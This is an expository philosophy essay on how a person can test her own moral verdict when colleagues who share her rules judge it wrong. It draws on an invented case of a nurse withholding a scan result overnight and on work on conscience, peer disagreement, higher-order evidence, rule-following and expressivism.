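# How an agent can check its own moral judgement when others, following the same rules, judge it wrong

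## What is the problem?

People who accept the same moral rules often disagree about what those rules require in a particular case. Both sides may be sincere, but if their verdicts conflict, at least one is mistaken. Writers on conscience have long asked what authority a person's own moral verdict has. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask how far someone should change her mind when she learns that a competent person disagrees with her, though they took up this question as a group only in this century. Both literatures bear on the practical question of how an agent can find out whether her own verdict is mistaken.

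In an invented case, a hospital ward has two rules, which are to tell patients the truth about their condition and not to cause avoidable serious harm. One evening a nurse reads a scan result showing that a patient is gravely ill. The patient asks her whether there is any news. No doctor who could explain the result will be on the ward until morning. The nurse thinks that hearing it now, with nobody to answer his questions, would do him serious harm that waiting until morning would avoid. She also thinks the truth rule lets her choose when to tell him, as long as she says nothing false. She tells him that the doctor will go through everything with him in the morning. Three colleagues on the same shift, who follow the same two rules, call this deception, because he asked for news that she had and will go to sleep believing there is none.

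The nurse and her colleagues all sincerely accept both rules. They disagree about a single claim, R: *withholding the result until morning is right, given the two rules.* The nurse believes R, and her colleagues believe R is false. We assume there is a fact about which side is right, as there would not be if they were arguing about a matter of taste.

The nurse also has to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement on it, but can only perform an action or not perform it. If the nurse suspends judgement on R and stays at her desk to think, the patient still does not hear his result tonight.

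### Three questions about one conviction

Suppose the nurse replies to her colleagues, "I honestly believe this is right." She could be answering any of three questions, which are easy to confuse.

One question is whether the nurse's conviction *makes* her act right. On most views it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* says that an act becomes no better or worse by being a matter of conscience, unless one is a relativist who holds that believing an act right makes it right for the believer. Some health workers refuse to perform abortions on grounds of conscience and others perform them on the same grounds, so an appeal to conscience cannot by itself show who is correct. The encyclopedia's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* finds the distinction between conviction and rightness in St Paul, for whom the moral law is the objective norm and conscience only the subjective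 one. The philosopher James Childress observed that people who appeal to conscience have usually given up trying to persuade others that the act is objectively right. The nurse has not given up, because she thinks that the ward's rules permit what she did and that her colleagues ought to be able to see it.

A different question is whether her conviction *excuses* her. In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1956) separated excuses from justifications. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In his example, a person who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp".

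In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa illustrates the same distinction with two cases of false statements. In the first, a villain threatens to kill your child unless you compliment his hideous sweater, so you do. The lie needs no excuse because it was permissible in the circumstances. In the second, a witness gives false testimony under police intimidation and sends an innocent person to prison. The threats are serious, but less serious than years in prison, so she acts wrongly, though the coercion may still excuse her. On Sliwa's account, an excuse shows that the wrong was not due to the lack of a morally adequate intention at the time of acting. The nurse seems to qualify, since she meant to spare a frightened man a terrible night, but she needs an excuse only if R is false, so pleading one would concede the point at issue. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mistaken *moral* belief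 can excuse as a mistaken factual belief can.

Another question is whether her conviction is *evidence* that the act is right. A meteorologist's belief that it will rain doesn't cause rain, but it is a good reason to take an umbrella, because meteorologists expect rain more often when it is coming. The nurse's belief in R might likewise be evidence for R, if nurses like her believe such things more often when they are true.

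The three questions can have different answers. Suppose the colleagues are correct. Then the nurse acted wrongly, but she may have an excuse, and her conviction may even have been decent evidence for R, just as a reliable test's result is decent evidence even when it is wrong. "She meant well" bears on the excuse, and "she is careful and has done this for twenty years" bears on the evidence, but neither makes the act right. The question of evidence matters most to an agent who wants to check her own judgement, because it is the only one of the three about whether her belief is a sign of anything beyond itself.

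### Sincerity, confidence, justification, truth

"Conviction" covers several different things. A judgement is *sincere* if the agent really holds it. *Confidence* is how strongly she holds it, and epistemologists often write it as a number from 0 to 1. A belief has *justification* if her reasons properly support it. *Truth* is separate from all of these. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology*, knowledge is at least roughly justified true belief. The account requires both justification and truth because a belief can have one without the other.

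In the ward, the nurse might sincerely believe R and yet be only 60 per cent confident of it. She might be 95 per cent confident because she dreads giving bad news and has stopped looking for reasons against waiting. She might have excellent reasons and still be wrong, for example because a note in the chart about the patient's fragile state referred to somebody else. Or she might reason carelessly and happen to be right. She can usually tell by introspection that she is sincere and roughly how confident she feels, but her colleagues are disputing whether her reasons are good and whether she is right.

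### Evidence about the act and evidence about the reasoner

*First-order evidence* bears directly on whether the act is right. It includes what the patient asked, what he took the nurse's answer to mean, and how badly the news would affect him at that hour. *Higher-order evidence* bears on whether the agent reasoned well. One example is that the nurse is in the fourteenth hour of her shift, which has no bearing on what patients deserve to hear.

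The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example, a pilot called Aisha. She reads her dials and maps, does the calculation and concludes that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings strongly support that conclusion. Then she checks her altitude and realises she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get the right answer only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless of her to head for Hawaii without taking the risk of hypoxia into account.

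In *Higher Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) uses an updated weather forecast as an example of ordinary new evidence. The update may oblige him to expect less sun tomorrow, but it does not suggest that he reasoned badly from the old forecast. Evidence that someone is tired, has taken a drug, or disagrees with competent and well-informed people does suggest that they reasoned badly. Such evidence applies only to the person it is about, so somebody reading the same dials on the ground has no reason to doubt their own reasoning because of Aisha's altitude.

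Aisha apparently cannot reply, "The readings support my conclusion, so my reasoning was sound, so I must be immune to hypoxia," because that argument relies on the very calculation in doubt. Many epistemologists conclude that she has to set the calculation aside when she judges how far to trust it, a requirement they call Independence. Others disagree, because her calculation was correct and if she abandons it she gives up a true belief that her evidence supports. Some of them would let her stay confident about the fuel while doubting that she had reasoned well, though it is odd to hold both attitudes at once.

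A colleague's objection can give the nurse evidence about the patient and about the nurse's own judgement at once. If she says, "He told me on Monday that he wants to hear things straight away," the nurse learns a new fact about the patient. If she says only, "I've looked at all of this and I think you're wrong," the nurse learns nothing new about the patient, and what the objection shows about the nurse's judgement depends on how good the colleague's judgement is. Epistemologists usually treat disagreement as a kind of higher-order evidence, though Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, treat that classification as a claim that needs examining.

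### Who counts as a peer

An *epistemic peer* is someone as well informed as the agent and as likely to judge the question correctly. Dissent from a peer might trouble the nurse, though dissent from a passing visitor would not do so much.

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, contrasts two definitions of a peer. On the first, peers share the same evidence and background knowledge and have equal intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and freedom from bias. On the second, peers are equally likely to be right about the question at hand. A professional mathematician has more mathematical ability than most people, but on an easy question like 4 × 12 she is no more likely to be right, so they are her peers only on the second definition. Cosker-Rowland favours the second definition for this reason, and adds that in practice we often have to estimate the likelihood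 from evidence and skill.

Peers about R need not match on every point, as long as their differences cancel out. For example, one colleague may have nursed for longer, while the nurse has spent a week with this patient, or one may be rested and the other exhausted.

The encyclopedia's entry on disagreement uses two examples to distinguish two ways of regarding someone as an equal. In the first, Janice and Danny have done maths homework together for years. When their answers differed, each turned out to be right 40 per cent of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining 20. So Danny should expect that, the next time they disagree, Janice is as likely to be right as he is. In the second, someone is very sure that global warming is happening and thinks Taylor is as good a judge of the matter as he is. But he also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny it, the odds would be 95 per cent that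 he was right and she was wrong. He regards her as his equal in general, but not on the supposition that they disagree. The nurse could easily regard her colleagues in this second way without noticing it. Philosophers of disagreement argue in large part about whether she is entitled to do so once the disagreement is out in the open.

### Putting numbers on evidence

To say that something is evidence leaves open how strong it is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising confidence, has a form that makes the strength explicit. It uses odds: a claim with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then

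posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In *Bayesian Updating*, their MIT course notes, Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through a medical test for a disease that half a per cent of people have. The test comes back positive for 99 per cent of those who have the disease and 2 per cent of those who do not. For a randomly chosen person, the prior odds of disease are 0.005 to 0.995, or about 1 to 200. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.99 / 0.02, or about 50. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, so a person who tests positive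 has a roughly 20 per cent chance of having the disease. This is because, among 1,000 people, about 5 have the disease and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 20 of the 995 who are healthy.

So a result can be strong evidence for a claim and still leave the claim improbable. We also need to know how often the test is positive in healthy people, as well as in people with the disease. If it were positive for 99 per cent of both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be worthless.

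The same arithmetic applies to the nurse's belief in R, at least if we are willing to assign probabilities to moral claims. The weight of her belief as evidence depends on how likely she would be to hold it if R were true, compared with if R were false. Her colleagues' dissent has a likelihood ratio too. Nobody on the ward knows these numbers, but the formula shows what they would need to find out.

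### Why checking is hard

Suppose the nurse takes the objection seriously and goes back over the two rules, the patient's question and the likely harm. R seems as obvious as before, but she has relied on the same judgement she was trying to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* compares this to asking a man whether he is honest. He would say yes whether or not he was, so his answer is almost no evidence of his honesty (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

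The agent could look at her record of past judgements. Suppose she recalls thirty earlier cases and finds that she judged nearly all of them well. If she assesses those judgements by her present ones, she will rate herself highly however bad a judge she is. If she defers to her colleagues instead, she still relies on her own judgement that they are competent and that this is the sort of question on which to defer.

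The problem extends beyond nurses. William Alston, whose work the same article describes, argued that no basic source of belief, whether perception, memory or reasoning, can be shown to be reliable without relying on that source at some point. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had already written that even if someone offered a mathematical proof that our faculties are sound, "to judge of a demonstration, a man must trust his faculties". Sanger's *Epistemic Circularity* uses the passage as an epigraph.

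Self-checking may still have some value. Barnett (2013) argues in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, with some qualifications, that consulting a doubtful source on its own reliability is no worse than consulting it on other matters. Perhaps the problem is only that one should not rely on a questionable source about anything. If so, whether the nurse can use her own judgement to check itself depends on how much, if at all, her colleagues' dissent casts doubt on it.

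Her colleagues are in the same position. They also went over the case and found their verdict plain. The encyclopedia's entry on conscience observes that people tend to treat their own conscience as giving the correct standard and other people's consciences as giving merely *their* standard. The nurse and her colleagues can each do this to the other. If "I have thought about it carefully and I can see that I'm right" were enough to settle the matter for the nurse, it would also be enough for her colleagues, and they cannot all be right about R. Neither side can show that it reasoned better just by saying so, but one of them may have, so it does not follow that all four should give way.

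The problem is harder if something has tampered with the nurse's judgement. Suppose that for several years a ward manager she admired praised staff who kept patients calm and shunned those who upset them. The nurse gradually came to count a patient's distress as serious harm almost automatically, and to count silence as deception hardly ever. She still accepts both rules and would be offended to hear otherwise. Unlike Aisha, who had an altimeter, she has no instrument to check her judgement against. Her reasoning feels as clear as it would if nobody had interfered with it, so she can't use that feeling to tell whether anyone has.

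Careful reasoning may not help her either. The entry on disagreement describes a man named Jack who hears a bump in the night and irrationally decides that there is an intruder in the house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His inference is faultless given his initial belief. The nurse may answer each of her colleagues' objections just as competently, starting from an understanding of harm and deception that somebody else has distorted. She also cannot simply assume that her own judgement is the distorted one and side with her colleagues, since the same manager may have trained all four.

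## What could make a sincere application of a shared rule wrong?

To judge R by the ward's two rules, the nurse and her colleagues must each find out what happened, decide whether the rules' wording covers it, weigh one rule against the other, and ask whether the purpose of either allows an exception. Sincere people can make mistakes at any of these steps.

### Facts, words, weights and purposes

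The nurse and a colleague may disagree only about the facts. The nurse expects the news to do the patient serious harm if he hears it tonight, while the colleague expects him to be shaken for an hour and then glad to know. They may also disagree about what the patient took the nurse's answer to mean. Neither is a moral question, and someone who knew the patient well could probably answer both. Lenman (2014) begins *Gibbardian Humility* with a mock dispute over whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end, and he immediately allows that one side may have a fact wrong.

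People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the rule covers the case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled cases surrounded by a penumbra of unsettled ones. Looking more closely at a bicycle won't settle whether the rule covers it, because nobody doubts what a bicycle is. Someone has to decide whether it resembles a car in the way that matters.

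Telling the patient "The scan was clear" would plainly break the truth rule. What the nurse actually said is a borderline case, like the bicycle, because every word was true but the patient may still have gone to sleep with a false belief. The harm rule has a penumbra too. A night of terror is worse than a stubbed toe but not as bad as a broken hip, and the words "serious harm" don't specify where the line falls.

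Now suppose all four agree that the answer was deceptive and that the truth would have done him serious harm. Both rules apply and require opposite things, and neither includes a ranking. The nurse and a colleague can then disagree without either having overlooked anything. The nurse thinks that a few hours' silence is a small breach of the rule against deception and that a night of terror is a large breach of the rule against harm. The colleague would put the rule against harm first only if the patient's life were in danger.

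They may also disagree about what a rule is for. Lon Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined that some local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but if the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, the memorial doesn't defeat that purpose. The nurse could likewise argue that if the truth rule exists so that patients can make their own decisions about treatment, and this patient has no decision to make before morning, then waiting deprives this patient of nothing the rule is meant to protect. Her colleagues may think the rule exists so that patients can rely on what the staff tell them, in which case it matters most when the staff have something to hide.

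In practice, these disagreements are hard to tell apart. A colleague who says only "That's deception" might mean that the patient now believes there is no news, that a true sentence can deceive, that no fright is bad enough to justify silence, or that patients have to be able to trust nurses. If the nurse replies by describing how frightened the patient was, she answers at most one of these objections.

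### Seeming right and being right

Hart's doubts concern the edges of a rule, but Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a doubt about the plain cases as well. Section 201, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, states a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action fits the rule on some reading. The nurse reads the truth rule as letting her choose when to speak. Suppose that next week she tells a patient something false and explains that the rule only covers questions put in writing. If she may always add another reading, she can never break the rule. She can't follow it either, because on other readings the same acts would conflict with it.

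Wittgenstein answers that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it. People show this grasp in what they call following the rule, and going against it, in actual cases. In section 202 he says that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. In section 258 he imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He has only his impression to go on in judging whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. So "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he concludes that here we can't talk about "right". Hegel had objected on similar grounds to making conviction the measure of right.

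Wittgenstein's remarks show that the nurse's conviction cannot make her application of the rules correct. If it did, she could not misapply them and would have nothing to check. The remarks do not show that she is wrong about R, because her rules, unlike a private diary, use ordinary words that other people also apply.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gave the paradox its best-known modern form. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers fit both functions. Kripke argues that nothing in her mind settles which one she meant, since the sceptic can reinterpret any instruction she gave herself. The same problem arises with "deception". Perhaps the nurse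 has always called it deception when staff kept a result from a patient who asked, but every earlier case came up in the daytime, with a doctor on the ward. Her past judgements fit both the ordinary idea of deception and one that excludes cases at night with no doctor on the ward.

Kripke's solution is to describe the conditions under which a community counts someone as following a rule, rather than look for the deciding fact inside one person. Teachers count a child as having grasped addition when her answers agree often enough with theirs. Someone considered on her own has only her inclination to answer one way or another, so the check has to come from the community's agreement. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, but many readers doubt that Wittgenstein held it, partly because he goes on in section 201 to call the paradox a misunderstanding.

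A vote of three to one doesn't settle R on Kripke's account, which relies on people agreeing over a long run of ordinary cases. People on the ward agree in that way about saying "The scan was clear", but not about what the nurse said. It's also unclear whose agreement would count. The community might be the night shift, the nursing profession, or everyone who uses the word "deception", including patients.

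A more serious objection is that a whole community can misapply its own rule. If the same manager trained everyone on the ward to think that silence never deceives, they would all agree, and they might all be wrong. Kripke denied that he was defining the correct answer as the one nearly everybody gives. But if he explains only when people may say that somebody follows a rule, he has not explained what the whole ward would be getting wrong. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, makes a related point against the philosopher Crispin Wright. We ordinarily think that learning what a word means commits us to using it in certain ways later. McDowell argues that if a community's judgements are held to no standard beyond its own agreement, this commitment disappears, and so does the idea that those judgements could be true of how things are independently of that agreement. Agreement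 may still be good evidence that people have applied a rule correctly, even if it is not what makes the application correct.

### What "wrong" would mean

What makes an application correct, if neither the nurse's impression nor the ward's agreement does, depends on what sort of thing a moral judgement is, and philosophers disagree about that.

A *moral realist* believes that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. On this view, the nurse is wrong about R if the nurse's judgement does not match those facts, even if every nurse in the country would have done the same. Checking has a point, because there is something to find out, but it may fail completely. Lenman describes an argument by Sharon Street that starts from evolution's influence on the moral judgements people tend to make. A realist might claim that evolution steered people towards the moral truth,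 but Street considers this scientifically indefensible. She argues that a realist who denies it has no reason to think that people's judgements reflect the truth at all.

Relativists make rightness depend on a person or a point of view, but they disagree about whose. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism*, which criticises the philosopher Gilbert Harman, distinguishes two positions. According to *agent relativism*, whether an act is right depends on features of the agent, usually her desires, interests or concerns. In one of Harman's examples, Stalin could be made to feel remorse for his killings but Hitler could not, so an agent relativist could hold that Stalin acted wrongly and Hitler did not.

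Under agent relativism, the nurse still has much to check, because she accepts the truth rule and presumably cares about honesty. Her act may therefore have been wrong given her own concerns, whatever she believes about it. But to find out, she would have to investigate herself as much as the patient. The view also has an ugly consequence when someone else changes what a person cares about. If a manager trained the nurse until nothing could make her care about deceiving patients, her deceptions would no longer be wrong.

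According to *appraiser relativism*, rightness depends on the moral view of whoever is judging the act. Harman compares this with physics, where an object's mass varies with the frame of reference. When the nurse says waiting was right, she means that it fits her moral view. A colleague who says it was wrong means that it conflicts with his, so both could be correct. If they are, the nurse can learn only her colleague's view from the objection.

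Whether both *are* correct depends on what a moral view includes. If it includes only the two rules, all four of them share the same view, and if the rules settle the case, somebody has misapplied them. If it also includes how a person weighs the rules and what she thinks they are for, the four may hold different views, and their quarrel over weights is hardly a disagreement. Either way, they can still be wrong about the facts.

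The same paper presents objections from Robert Streiffer. Suppose Smith says that stealing money is immoral, and Jones replies, "That's true: stealing money is immoral." Jones seems to be spelling out what he has just said. But if appraiser relativism is correct, he first endorses a claim about Smith's moral view and then makes a different claim about his own. Harman's main argument for relativism is that some moral disputes never end, but people can fail to settle a question that has an answer. For example, two people might guess whether Vancouver Island had an odd or an even number of inhabitants exactly a thousand years ago. One of them is right, though nobody will ever know which. Streiffer suggests that many moral disputes persist because people lack an adequate and generally accepted idea of, for example, what a person is. That would place these disputes in Hart's penumbra. A relativist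 can reply that the two guessers lack only information, which a time machine could supply, whereas some moral disputes might continue even if everyone had all the information there is.

*Expressivists* think that a moral judgement expresses something like a desire or a plan, rather than describing anything. When Lenman says that torture is wrong, he takes himself to be expressing his unwillingness to accept his community being governed by any code that permits it. On this account the nurse and her colleagues really do disagree, because they disagree about what to do, but it is harder to see how either side could be *mistaken*. Bex-Priestley (2018) explains the problem in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. Someone who thinks that grass is green but that she might be mistaken believes that her belief might not represent reality accurately. But if "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval,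 it is unclear what the disapproval might fail to do.

Simon Blackburn has given the best-known answer. He is a *quasi-realist*, an expressivist who tries to earn the right to talk about moral truth and moral mistakes as realists do. He admires certain qualities in people who make moral judgements, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people's defects in these respects lead them to bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he worries that he is mistaken, he worries that he would change his mind if he improved in these respects. On this account, checking makes good sense because the nurse who finds out more about the patient and imagines herself in his bed is improving in ways that might change her mind.

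### Egan's argument about fundamental error

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argued that Blackburn's account can explain many worries about moral error but breaks down when the error is fundamental. He calls a belief *stable* if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to give it up. A person's idea of improvement may itself change along the way, so Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, proposes that she must endorse each change at the time she makes it. If her belief is stable in that sense, there is no rational way for her to abandon it. A *fundamental* error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken. Following Bex-Priestley's account of the argument, an expressivist would have to reason roughly like this:

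1. I am not special. There is no kind of moral error that others can make and that I can rule out in my own case without looking at any evidence about myself.
2. Other people can be fundamentally mistaken. Imagine a Caligula whose beliefs and desires fit together perfectly and who thinks that torturing people is the thing to do. Nothing he would call an improvement would change his mind. I can still call his belief false, because to do so I need only express my own opposition to torture.
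3. For a moral belief of mine to be mistaken is for some improvement to be able to lead me to abandon it.
4. If the belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to abandon it.
5. So I cannot coherently think that a moral belief of mine is both stable and mistaken.
6. So I can rule out, in my own case, an error that Caligula can make. That contradicts the first step.

Blackburn replied that Egan had failed to distinguish changes that *are* improvements from changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. A belief might survive every change its holder would regard as an improvement and still not survive a real improvement. Ridge accepts this but thinks a quasi-realist still has to say what state of mind someone is in when she thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." This is difficult because the changes she approves of are the same ones she regards as improvements.

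Lenman answers Egan by asking what is bad about smugness. He treats it as a vice in people arguing with one another, and treats its opposite, having no confidence in one's own convictions, as a vice too. He quotes Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, who observed that a person nobody could persuade would get little out of moral discussion, while a pushover would be open to manipulation. The virtue between these vices involves reciprocity, in that I should not demand that you be humbler, or readier to change your mind, than I am prepared to be. An expressivist can accept this as easily as anyone, so she need not claim any privilege over the people she argues with.

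Lenman also thinks that fundamental disagreement between people is rare. People who bother to argue normally assume they might make progress, and even their deep disagreements take place against "a massive background of agreement". To find a clear exception, he invents the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in declaring them wrong, because he thinks moral thought exists to help people live together and he does not have to live with the Others. He would worry more about people on Earth becoming so divided that they could no longer share a moral community.

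This fits the ward well, since the nurse and her colleagues share their rules and have to go on working together. But Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, objects that the Others are distant from us only by accident. If they came to Earth and we had to live with them, Lenman could no longer dismiss them. Fundamental disagreement among human beings may be rare, but it is possible, and Lenman has not explained how an expressivist could think that she is the one who is wrong.

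Ridge offers a more technical reply. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he isn't absolutely certain, so he allows that he might drop it and it might not fall. Similarly, the nurse can think that her belief would survive every improvement but, because she isn't certain of this, also think that it could be mistaken. Anyone who was certain would already be smug, whatever her theory of ethics. Gamester replies that this only lets the nurse think, "My belief is stable, and it could be mistaken." Egan's challenge is to make sense of the thought "It could be that my belief is stable *and* mistaken." On Ridge's account, the possibilities in which the nurse is mistaken are ones in which her belief turns out not to be stable.

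Bex-Priestley agrees that the asymmetry remains. An expressivist has to accept that her own stable moral beliefs are true, and no realist would accept that. Bex-Priestley thinks this is harmless, because he can still doubt each of his moral beliefs, and he has learned from experience that other people can find the moral truth as well as he can. He only has to deny that any of his false moral beliefs are beyond correction.

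Gamester thinks this is partly right. If your outlook is less informed and less coherent than mine, I have a principled reason to think you more exposed to error. I have no such reason if your outlook is no worse than mine by my own standards, and favouring mine because it is mine would be arbitrary. He proposes that a moral claim is determinately correct only if inquiry from every reasonable outlook would support it. If the nurse and an equally thoughtful colleague would still disagree about R after every possible improvement, R would be neither determinately correct nor determinately incorrect, and neither of them would have an advantage. Gamester suspects that few real disputes are like this.

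So Egan's asymmetry remains, at least for an expressivist who follows Blackburn's account. Lenman explains why she need not behave smugly, but that concerns how people should treat each other in an argument, not which thoughts they can coherently have. Gamester removes the asymmetry between reasonable people, but has to give up a determinate answer wherever they would never agree. He keeps the asymmetry for outlooks that are worse by one's own standards.

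The asymmetry makes less difference to the nurse than one might expect. Suppose she is an expressivist and suspects that the ward manager shaped what she counts as harm. She admires being well informed, so she can worry that she would drop her standards if she learned how she came by them. She can also consider, as Gamester suggests, that expressivism may be false, in which case even her best-tested judgement might be mistaken. But as an expressivist, she cannot think that she is wrong in a way that no discovery, argument or change of heart she would welcome could correct. A realist can think this about herself but can't do anything about it, because every check she would trust would leave her belief in place.

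## Does sincere conviction make an action right?

Suppose the nurse had given in to her colleagues and told the patient his result that night, while still believing that this would seriously harm him and that the rules forbade it. If her colleagues are right, she did what the rules require. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6*, held that someone in her position still acts badly, because she acts against her conscience. He also held that if she follows a mistaken conscience, her sincerity does not make the act good.

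### Why a mistaken conscience binds

Aquinas takes conscience to be the application of a person's knowledge to a particular act. He writes in *De veritate* that people apply their knowledge both when they deliberate about what to do and when they examine what they have already done. So the nurse's conscience is her thinking about how the two rules apply to this patient, not a separate voice she consults afterwards. It can be mistaken, like any other thinking.

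Some theologians held that a mistaken conscience binds only when the act is indifferent, meaning neither good nor bad in itself, such as picking up a leaf from the ground. On their view, if a woman's conscience wrongly forbids her to pick up the leaf, she ought to leave it. But if her conscience commands something bad in itself, or forbids something good and necessary for salvation, she may ignore it without fault. The view is attractive because it is not obvious why a false verdict should oblige anyone to do anything.

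Aquinas argues that acting against one's own judgement is wrong even when that judgement is mistaken, because the will can only aim at things as reason presents them. He believes that faith in Christ is good and necessary for salvation. But if a woman's reason presents that faith as bad and she adopts it anyway, her choice is bad because she is choosing what she takes to be bad. He compares this to disobeying a Roman official. A proconsul's order does not bind a subject if the emperor has forbidden what it commands. But a subject who believes that the proconsul's order is the emperor's, and ignores it, is defying the emperor as far as he knows.

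Someone who knew that her reason contradicted God's law would not have to follow her reason, but Aquinas observes that it would then not be wholly mistaken. The nurse cannot go on thinking, "My conscience tells me to wait, and my conscience is wrong," because once she believes her conscience is wrong, she has changed her mind about waiting.

Following a mistaken conscience may be wrong too. Aquinas cites the people who killed the apostles and who, according to the Gospel of John, would think they were serving God. They followed their reason but did evil. Aquinas explains this with a principle from the early Christian writer Dionysius that a single defect is enough to make a thing bad. An act is therefore bad if it is bad in itself or if the agent believes it is bad. On this account, the nurse acts well only if she believes her act is good and it is also good in itself.

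### When ignorance excuses, and a trap

An act that is bad in itself may still have an excuse. Aquinas thinks that acts are morally good or bad only so far as they are voluntary, so ignorance excuses an act if it makes the act involuntary. It does not make the act involuntary if the agent wanted to be ignorant or neglected to learn something she ought to know. In his example, a man who sleeps with another man's wife, believing that he is obliged to, has no excuse, because he is mistaken about God's law, which he ought to know. A man who does so believing that she is his own wife is mistaken about a circumstance, and his ignorance excuses him if he was not negligent. He still earns no credit, because such ignorance removes the moral goodness of an act as well as its badness.

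If the nurse relied on a misfiled note in the chart, she resembles the second man. If she is wrong about what counts as deception, she resembles neither man closely, because she knows the rule and the circumstances but has misjudged whether the rule covers them. On Aquinas's principle, we would have to ask whether a nurse ought to know what counts as deceiving a patient, and it would be hard to argue that she need not. It is harder to say whether she has an excuse if a manager trained her to misjudge it.

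Now suppose the nurse's mistake does come from negligence. Over the years she has had many chances to find out what patients make of answers like hers, and she has never bothered. She does wrong without excuse if she follows her conscience, and she also does wrong if she goes against it. Aquinas raises this as an objection to his own view, because it seems unreasonable that a person should have to sin whatever she does.

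Aquinas answers with the case of a man who wants empty glory. The man sins if he does his duty for applause, and he also sins if he neglects it. But he can avoid both sins by giving up his desire for applause. In the same way, the negligent person can give up her mistake, since she could have avoided it and can still overcome it. Aquinas concludes that she cannot avoid sinning only for as long as she keeps the mistake.

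The comparison is not quite fair to the nurse. A vain man can usually tell that he wants applause, but the nurse does not know that she is mistaken, so she sees nothing to give up. Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa Theologica* that an ignorant man does not sin continually, but only when he ought to be acquiring the knowledge. That places the nurse's fault in the years when she did not ask, which explains why we might blame her, but it does less to show how she can escape tonight. For that, she needs some sign that she should look into the matter, and enough time to do so. Her colleagues' objection gives her the sign, and she has a few hours because the patient is still waiting for his result. If she had been alone on the ward, her mistake would have been just as negligent, but she would have had no particular reason to look for it that night.

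### Kant on what conscience cannot get wrong

Immanuel Kant appears to say the opposite of Aquinas. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he writes that there is no such thing as an erring conscience or, in another translation, that an erring conscience is an absurdity. In the next sentence he says that people do misjudge their duty, so he does not seem to be claiming that sincere people are always right about it.

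Kant separates two judgements. The *objective* judgement is about whether something is a duty, and a person can get it wrong. The *subjective* judgement is about whether she has put the matter to her practical reason, the reason she uses to decide what to do. Kant thinks she cannot be wrong about this, because if she were, she would have made no moral judgement at all, and there would be nothing to be right or wrong about. On his view, the nurse may be mistaken in thinking it right to wait, but not in thinking that she has judged it right.

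Knappik and Mayr (2019) argue in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity* that Kant changed his mind about conscience around 1790. In his earlier lectures, he treated conscience much as Aquinas did, as a capacity that judges actions and can err. In his later work, conscience judges only the agent's own judging. They quote a 1791 essay in which he also argues that if conscience could err, we could never be certain that we had acted rightly, because even the judge of last resort might be wrong. This argument is weak, since perhaps we never can be certain of that.

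It is also doubtful whether people are so reliable about their own judging. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Pure Reason*, Kant (1793) describes conscience as a judgement about whether reason has examined the act "with all diligence", and people often think they have been diligent when they have not. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he warns that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be certain that his purpose was pure in even one action. People may think they are virtuous when they were merely too weak to risk a crime. By the same reasoning, the nurse can't be certain that she kept quiet out of mercy rather than dread of the conversation.

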